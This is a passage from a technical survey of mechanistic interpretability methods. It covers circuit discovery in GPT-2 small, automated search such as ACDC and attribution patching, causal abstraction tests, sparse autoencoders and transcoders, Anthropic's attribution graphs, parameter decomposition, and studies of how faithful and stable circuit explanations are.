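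They worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they patched only its direct route to the logits, leaving out any effect through other heads. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this on other names, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

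The researchers next investigated why these name mover heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". They patched the routes from earlier heads into the name movers' queries, the signals that determine where a head attends. They then used the same method to trace back from the heads they found, and ended up with 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | What the heads do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy "John" onto the next word, "went" | Patching their route to the induction heads lowers the logit difference |
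| Duplicate token heads | Link the second "John" to the first | They attend to earlier copies of a token even in random text |
| Induction heads | Find the first "John" by way of "went" | They continue repeated sequences of random tokens |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Patching their route to the name movers moves attention back to "John" |
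| Name mover heads | Copy the name they attend to into the output | Patching their direct route to the logits; the copying test |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | The same tests, with the opposite sign |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the name movers are off | The search repeated without the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads mainly use the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. The researchers found this by patching the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs on altered sentences. Changing the position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads had. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect.

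When the researchers switched off all three name movers, they were surprised to find that backup heads took over, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. An engineer who deleted the name movers to stop this behaviour would hardly have changed it.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's mean output over the three-name sentences. The model kept 87% of its original logit difference. The MLP layers ran as usual, so the circuit explains only the role of the attention heads. Some harsher tests found large gaps in that explanation.

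The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They tested passages that introduced John and Mary, added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and then had John hand something over. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

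Simple patching would have missed much of this. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" in the same task, patching whole heads found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Adding noise also picked out different heads from swapping names. With noise, the name movers attended almost equally to the two names, and restoring the S-inhibition heads no longer corrected this, which suggests that the noise had disrupted the mechanism itself.

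### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. Starting at the output and working back, it replaces the value on one connection with the value from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the connection for good if

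KL(full model, circuit without the connection) − KL(full model, circuit so far) < τ

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But the algorithm is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a deletion. If either of two connections would be enough, it deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit can depend on the order of testing. The result can also depend on the replacement values. On two tiny networks with known circuits, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros but did badly when it used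 values from other inputs.

ACDC also needs a new run of the model for every connection it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating every effect from the slope of the output:

estimated change = gradient of the output measure × (new activation − old activation)

Researchers run the model once on each prompt to get the activations, then use a single backward pass to get the gradients for every component. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation. In the two-neuron network at x = 2, raising a by 1 adds 1 to y directly and subtracts 4 through b, so the gradient is −3.

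| Change to a | Estimated change in y | True change in y |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 5, starting at x = 2 | −6 | −6 |
| From 3 to 7, starting at x = 2 | −12 | −4 |
| From 7 to 3, starting at x = 4 | −4 | +4 |

In the middle row, b reaches zero partway and can't fall any further, so the estimate is three times too large. In the bottom row, b starts at zero and the gradient doesn't reflect that it will switch back on, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

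*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used attribution patching to score every connection and kept the connections with the highest scores. The researchers couldn't use KL divergence as the measure because it is at its minimum when the circuit is still the full model, so every gradient there is zero. With logit differences and similar measures, their method recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. The estimates were poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). But picking out a circuit requires only a rough ranking, and the researchers suggest using attribution patching to discard most connections before running ACDC on the rest.

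Another approach is to learn the circuit by gradient descent. Each component or connection i gets a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, which blends its activations on the two prompts:

value passed on = mᵢ × (clean value) + (1 − mᵢ) × (corrupted value)

Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks. In outline, the loss is

loss = KL(full model, masked model) + λ × (amount of the model kept)

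The KL term favours masks that preserve the model's output, the other term favours small circuits, and λ sets the balance between them. After training, the researcher rounds each mask value to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, subnetwork probing, which masks components. Edge pruning masks the connections between them. Training adjusts all the masks together, whereas ACDC tests connections in a fixed order.

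In desiderata-based masking, the researcher instead specifies what the output should become when she patches the right components with activations from another prompt. Training then looks for a small set of components that produces this result. For example, she might require the patch to change which person the answer refers to but not the answer's format. This is closer to what an engineer wants, because the requirements describe both what should change and what should stay the same.

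### Larger models and longer outputs

Automated methods have worked on models roughly a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, though the computing power they need varies widely. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports a circuit in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to write code. The search used 32 H100s, which are data-centre GPUs. According to the paper, circuits in large models can still have hundreds of connections even after very heavy pruning, and someone then has to work out what those connections do.

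Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested attribution patching on models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that most of the error comes from the way later components respond to a patch, as it did in the two-neuron network. Their correction adds a term for how the gradient itself changes:

corrected estimate = gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and recalculate both terms at each one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

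| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on indirect objects but barely helps on factual recall. Engineers looking for the components that supply a fact should therefore check attribution scores with exact patches before relying on them.

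On the models with 8 billion parameters or more, a one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Zhang and Wang compare this with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several points between the old activation and the new one, which would take about 25 GPU-days. A comparison with exact patching would be less favourable to the correction, because patching one head exactly needs only a forward pass, while the correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each of them on 50 short prompts takes about 51,000 runs, which is practical. Approximations are worth using despite their errors when a researcher wants to screen the model's roughly 460,000 MLP neurons, or all the connections between its components, and then patch a shortlist exactly.

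Some researchers apply attribution to learned features instead of heads and neurons. They obtain the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Zhang and Wang point out that the autoencoder's nonlinear steps add another source of error, and they leave measuring it to future work.

Long outputs are a harder problem than large models. Zhang and Wang measure the probability of one correct next token after changing one token in the prompt, and they list changes that span several tokens as future work. A researcher could score a longer answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

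log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 given token 1) + …

But this method scores only one wording of an answer. Suppose an engineer wants to find the components that make a model give legal advice. If a patch makes the model give the same advice in different words, the score falls as though the advice had disappeared. She could generate complete answers after each patch and have someone judge them, but each test would then require many runs of the model instead of one. Attribution patching can't directly replace these tests because it needs a gradient, and neither choosing each word nor judging the finished text provides one.

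## How do researchers work out what those parts compute?

Patching finds the components that affect a behaviour, but an engineer who wants to change them also needs to know what they compute. Wang and colleagues worked out by hand what their 26 attention heads computed, guessing what each group did and designing a separate test for each guess. Researchers can now do this more systematically by writing their guess as a small causal model and testing it against the network. They can also train a second system to split the network's activations or weights into simpler pieces, then try to interpret those pieces.

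### Testing a proposed algorithm

Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test of a causal model with a network that adds three numbers and has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Suppose a researcher thinks the network adds the first two numbers and keeps the third one separate until the end:

S1 = x₁ + x₂

w = x₃

S2 = S1 + w

She also has to guess which part of the network holds each value. This matching of variables to parts is called an alignment, and in hers L3 holds S1 and L1 holds w.

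She tests it with an interchange intervention, which applies the same patch to both the causal model and the network. On the base input [1, 3, 5], the causal model computes S1 = 4 and answers 9. On the source input [4, 5, 6], it computes S1 = 9. If she runs the causal model on the base input again but sets S1 to 9, it answers 9 + 5 = 14. She then runs the network on the base input with L3 set to its value from the source input. If the network also outputs 14, she has some evidence that L3 holds S1.

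Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the causal model agree. Two invented networks illustrate this measure. Both add any three numbers correctly by outputting L1 + L3, and neither uses L2.

Network A: L3 = x₁ + x₂ and L1 = x₃

Network B: L3 = x₁ and L1 = x₂ + x₃

The base input in every row of the table is [1, 3, 5].

| Source input | Causal model | Network A | Network B |
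|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5, 6] | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| [4, 3, 6] | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| [2, 0, 7] | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| [6, 3, 1] | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 50% |

A test that only compares inputs with outputs could not distinguish these networks. The choice of source inputs also matters, because network B passes whenever the source and base have the same middle number. If a researcher used only sources with a 3 in the middle, both networks would score 100%.

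According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the simple causal model. The causal model is then a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

This method gives an engineer a variable and its location. If she wanted network A to cap the sum of the first two numbers at 10, she could change L3 alone. Network B has no component that holds this sum, so she would have to make the change some other way.

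### Finding a variable that is spread across neurons

The method needs a good guess about the algorithm and a good guess about the alignment. The number of possible alignments in a large model is astronomical, and the right one may not involve whole neurons at all. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the second problem with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

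h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The answer is "true" if the output is positive, and the network gets all four cases right. The proposed causal model stores the two inputs in variables V₁ and V₂ and then combines them. The obvious alignment matches V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

With the base input (false, true) and the source input (true, true), swapping V₁ makes the causal model output "true". Swapping h₁ gives the network h₁ = 0.60 from the source and h₂ = 0.94 from the base. The network's output is then −0.26, which means "false", so the alignment fails.

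It fails because the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20°, which mixes them across both neurons. Rotating the activations back separates them again:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

If the researcher swaps y₁ instead and then undoes the rotation, the network outputs 0.08 and answers "true", as the causal model predicts. The network did encode V₁, but along a direction that spans both neurons.

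Over all 16 pairs of base and source, swapping y₁ gives 100% accuracy. Swapping h₁ gives 94%, since only the pair above fails. But the correct answer is "false" in 12 of the 16 tests, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. A researcher should compare a score like 94% with this kind of baseline before concluding that she has found the variable.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it:

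1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations at a chosen place.
2. Multiply both sets of activations by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k numbers of the rotated base activations with those from the source.
4. Undo the rotation and let the rest of the network run.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the causal model's prediction.

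This training changes only R. The network's weights, the causal model, the place and k all stay fixed. If there are several variables, each gets its own set of rotated dimensions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a further set for activity unrelated to any of the variables.

In the original method, researchers have to find a suitable k, the number of dimensions each variable gets, by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a mask, learned during training, that sets the number. The paper applied the method to Alpaca, a language model.

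Geiger and colleagues tested their method on two tasks with obvious algorithms. In one, the network receives two pairs of items and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The researchers found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with 100% accuracy. They could not break these directions down into representations of the individual items, so the network had computed the two comparisons.

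The other task was to judge whether one sentence implies another when the sentences differ by a single word. The causal model had one true-or-false variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". The alignment between this variable and the network also scored 100%. But when the researchers examined the part of activation space they had matched to the variable, they found that it held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. An engineer who wanted to correct how the model handles one pair of words would probably have to look later in the network, where it compares them.

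Distributed alignment search finds a direction, or a group of directions, for a variable that an engineer has already thought of. If the network uses an algorithm that nobody has proposed, the search won't reveal it.

### Learning features without a hypothesis

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network's features have overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. This makes it hard for researchers who don't have a hypothesis to work out what a part computes by looking at what each neuron responds to.

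An invented example with two neurons and three features shows how this can work:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 takes part in all three features, so its activation is hard to interpret on its own. Later layers can still distinguish the features. When the text is about tax law, a component that reads along the tax-law direction gets 1, while components that read along the other two directions get −0.5, which they can ignore by treating negative values as zero. The arrangement works poorly if features often occur together. A text about both tax law and rain gives the activations (−1, 0), and the components for those two features each get only 0.5. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for features that rarely occur together.

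A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It converts an activation vector x from the model into a much longer list of feature activations z, then uses the list to rebuild x. In its simplest form:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss is the error in rebuilding x, and the second is λ times the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Training uses the model's activations on a large amount of text and changes only the autoencoder's weights.

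The second term matters because there are many ways to rebuild the same vector. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so an autoencoder could rebuild the tax-law vector exactly with tax law at 1 and the others at 0, or with tax law at 6 and the others at 5. The sums are 1 and 16, so the penalty is much smaller for the first, which is the one a person would understand. But the penalty also makes the rebuilt vector slightly inaccurate. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when tax law is at 0.9 rather than 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error in rebuilding x.

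The autoencoder gives an engineer a list of unnamed directions. Researchers usually name a feature by reading passages of text that activate it and checking which output tokens it makes more likely.

### Following one feature to the next

A list of features doesn't show how the model computes one feature from another. MLP layers make this hard to trace because a feature typically involves many neurons, each applying its own nonlinear function. The effect of one feature on another therefore depends on the rest of the input.

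Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this with a transcoder, which learns to replace the MLP layer. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the layer's input and tries to produce the layer's output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to a biological model, gives the loss as

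loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. Suppose feature i is in an early layer and feature j in a later one. The contribution that i makes to j directly through the stream, leaving out attention, is

(activation of i) × (direction i writes · direction j reads)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the product of the two directions depends only on the transcoders' weights, so a researcher can calculate it once and use it for every prompt. If that product is 0.5 and i has an activation of 3, i adds 1.5 to the input of j.

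Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders' features were at least as sparse, faithful and easy to interpret as those from sparse autoencoders. They also used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small completes dates, the behaviour Conmy and colleagues used to test their automated search.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended this approach to one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced every MLP layer with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an experimental 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku.

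The result is a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers but uses features instead of MLP neurons. For the 18-layer model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set left out prompts on which the original was wrong or was more than 80% confident, so it excluded the easiest cases.

A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers adapt it to each prompt they study. They run the original model, fix the attention patterns and the scaling of the stream at their values from that run, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The adapted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms stand for whatever the features miss, and nobody can interpret them.

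With these values fixed, the effect of one feature on the next is linear, and the researchers can draw it as a graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. An edge from node s to node t has the value

A(s, t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the least influential ones. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

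In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the link from Dallas to Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to features that promote the word "Austin". Another path ran from "capital" to features that promote the names of capitals in general. The researchers also found a shortcut that didn't go through Texas.

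The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals and hardly affected the Texas features. The researchers then took the California features from a version of the prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention on a variable called "state", except that the researchers found the variable in the graph instead of proposing it beforehand.

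Graphs can also reveal algorithms that nobody would be likely to propose. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit, rather than carrying digits as people do at school. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which was still about the right size but had the wrong last digit.

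Naming the features was difficult even for addition, where the researchers could check every pair of two-digit numbers. One feature responds to adding a 6 and a 9, but the researchers had thought it represented any sum ending in 5 when they judged only by examples of text. An engineer who made the same mistake would expect changing this feature to affect 7 + 8 as well.

### When the graphs are useful

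Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Many of the failures involve attention. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the role of the induction heads, which older methods had already revealed. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that explains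 attention patterns through pairs of features and adds this information to the graphs.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be the ones that matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default and are suppressed when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher has to notice that these features are missing. The Anthropic team did so by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

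Sometimes a single feature is too narrow to cover every case an engineer wants to change. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. An engineer who wanted to change when the model uses that word would have to find a group of features, and she couldn't be sure she had found them all.

Later work has made the graphs less laborious and applied them to more kinds of models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software that Anthropic released for producing them on publicly available models. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features, which is the slowest part of the work for people. It tested this on a single model, with 15 existing graphs for reference. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) produces graphs for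 a version of Gemma 3 that handles both images and text, though human experts still work out the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) produces graphs for models that generate images.

Researchers also may not need learned features. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did better than neurons on all their measures, in a comparison that set weakly active neurons to zero. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neuron circuits that are as small and as faithful as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. It argues that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, instead of the neurons' own activations. The paper also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using only the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with similar results. *Comparing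 Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are single neurons "in disguise", especially in late layers.

An attribution graph shows an engineer the steps behind one answer and gives her a set of features to act on while the model runs. It doesn't show which weights to change, because features, unlike neurons, aren't part of the model. Cross-layer features make those weights harder to find, since a single feature can stand for work that the model does in several layers. On one prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven steps, all involving Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the engineer can't tell from it which layers to edit.

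### Splitting up the weights themselves

Retraining and model editing both change weights, so an engineer would ideally have an explanation in terms of weights. The individual numbers in a weight matrix are usually the wrong units. Take a layer that multiplies its input by

W = [3 1; 1 3]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Suppose that it only ever receives two kinds of input, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and turns them into (4, 4) and (2, −2). Every number in the matrix affects both outputs. But W is also the sum of two simpler matrices:

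[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The matrix [2 2; 2 2] produces the whole output for (1, 1) and gives zero for (1, −1), while [1 −1; −1 1] does the reverse. An engineer who wants to remove the response to (1, −1) can subtract [1 −1; −1 1] from W. This changes all four entries of W but not its response to (1, 1).

Parameter decomposition looks for pieces like these in a trained network. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, meaning that it reads from one direction v and writes to one direction u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) writes the output of a weight matrix for an input x as

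output = sum over pieces c of g_c × (v_c · x) × u_c

Here g_c is positive if piece c matters for that token and zero otherwise. The connection that the engineer removed from the bank's loan-risk model is such a piece, since it reads the number of moves and writes to the neuron u.

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used larger pieces, each of which could cover the entire network. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces had to add up to the original weights, and the method aimed to make each piece as simple as possible and to use as few as possible for any one input. For every input, it used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered most and ran the network again with only those. Training then adjusted the pieces so that this second run gave the same output as the original.

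Storing many pieces the size of the whole model takes too much memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition therefore uses rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices. It also trains a small network to predict g_c, the importance of each piece for each token. To test the predictions, it multiplies every piece by a random number between g_c and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays unchanged and a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. If the predictions are right, the model's output should hardly change.

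The method shrinks the pieces in random combinations because removing all the supposedly unimportant ones together could hide a mistake. If one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both has no effect, so they would look unimportant. But removing either one alone would change the output, which matters to an engineer who plans to edit only one of them.

Random combinations can still miss the harmful ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for the combination that damages the output most, and trains the pieces to withstand it. The method split the 24 weight matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into pieces. The model uses about 10,000 of these pieces, of which about 205 matter for any one token.

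The next table shows the model's loss on new text with different sets of pieces. A lower loss means better predictions. The last column shows how much of the original model's training it would take to reach the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
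| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

A model that uses only the pieces the method counts as important therefore works, but about as well as the original did an eighth of the way through its training. A long enough search also still finds harmful combinations. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such attack.

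They also compared their pieces with transcoders. For a given number of active units, their pieces reproduced the model's predictions better when each method used its usual training objective, but had no general advantage when both used the same one. Their method still has the advantage of covering attention layers as well as MLPs. Many of its pieces span several attention heads, including the pieces for attending to the previous token. If this is also true of other models, an engineer who edits or retrains one head at a time will often change only part of the mechanism.

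An engineer editing a model needs to know which weights to change and on which inputs they matter, and parameter decomposition comes closest of these methods to telling her. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to rewrite by hand the part of their small model that predicts emotions, and they call this rewrite a proof of concept. But their model has about half as many parameters as GPT-2 small, whereas Anthropic produced its graphs for a commercial model.

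## How far can these explanations be trusted?

An engineer who acts on a wrong explanation changes the wrong weights, so she needs to test the explanation first. Researchers test circuits mainly by ablation, which means replacing the activations of chosen components so that they no longer carry information about the input. A circuit is faithful if the model keeps the behaviour when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. It is complete if it includes every component that contributes, so that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour. It is minimal if every component in it is necessary for the behaviour.

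The faithfulness test compares only outputs, so *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls what the test measures behavioural faithfulness. The paper's own standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires each step of the explanation to match what the model computes at that step.

Testing completeness and minimality means testing combinations of components, and there are usually far too many to test them all. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, while one with 400 has 2^400 (Senthil Kumar, 2026, *Circuit Condensation*). Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small contains only 26 attention heads, but they could still test only a sample of its subsets. Senthil Kumar ran exhaustive tests on 19 very small circuits, in models retrained to make their circuits smaller. Eleven were exactly minimal, and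 the other eight contained connections that the behaviour didn't need. For most published circuits, the evidence for completeness and minimality is much weaker than the evidence for faithfulness.

### One circuit, many scores

The usual faithfulness score for the indirect-object task is

share recovered = (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (logit difference of the full model)

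Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) scored the same circuit again with small changes to the method. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when the ablation used activations from one other sentence instead of the mean over many, and when it was applied at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favours the wrong name. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

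Even the order of the arithmetic matters, as two invented prompts show:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which in this example gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 138%. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore describes the model's average behaviour on these sentences better than its behaviour on any one of them. An engineer who reads "87%" may think the explanation covers a wider range of inputs than it does.

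The choice of ablation also partly determines which behaviour the circuit explains. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiled program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of earlier tokens that are the letter x. One connection carries each token's position to the attention head. If a researcher replaces that signal with the one from another input, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every input. She would therefore leave the connection out of the circuit. If she replaces the signal with zero, the head loses the position information, so she would include the connection.

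ACDC did poorly on such networks when it replaced activations with values from other inputs, because Conmy and colleagues compared its circuits with the ones that are correct when activations are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues instead used the correct circuits for the replacement being tested, ACDC and two other search methods recovered the circuits in both test networks perfectly.

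An engineer should therefore test a circuit with the ablation that most resembles her planned change. If she plans to delete a head, she should use zero ablation, because mean ablation preserves what the head contributes to every sentence and so can't reveal the side effects of losing it.

### Circuits found on slightly different data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measure how much it varies. They found circuits for three standard tasks (identifying indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and comparing years) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using attribution patching and several of its variants.

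The effect of an individual connection varies from prompt to prompt. When researchers calculated these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They then drew 100 datasets from the original prompts by sampling with replacement, so that each dataset left out some prompts and repeated others, and searched for a circuit on each one. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

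| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 connections each, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72. Resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. This may be because a resampled dataset contains fewer distinct prompts, so a few unusual ones can have more influence. The rows also don't cover exactly the same tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject–verb sentences.

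The settings of the search mattered even more. On the year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two groups of settings gave circuits with errors of 19% and 20%. One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, but they shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). An engineer who had run just one of these searches would have had no reason to suspect that the other would find a mostly different circuit.

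These results make it less certain that an engineer can locate the mechanism, which is the first thing she needs, but they may overstate the problem. Some of the circuits were poor, so they could be expected to vary. For indirect objects in the same Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The index also gives every connection equal weight, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that there could be a stable core surrounded by less important connections that vary. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. An engineer could use the same resampling to find the components that appear consistently, and consider only those for editing.

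### Many explanations of one small network

More data would reduce some of this variation, but it wouldn't help if several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that this happens in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

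The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. On average, each circuit had 536 valid sets of labels. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions gave a perfect score. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm.

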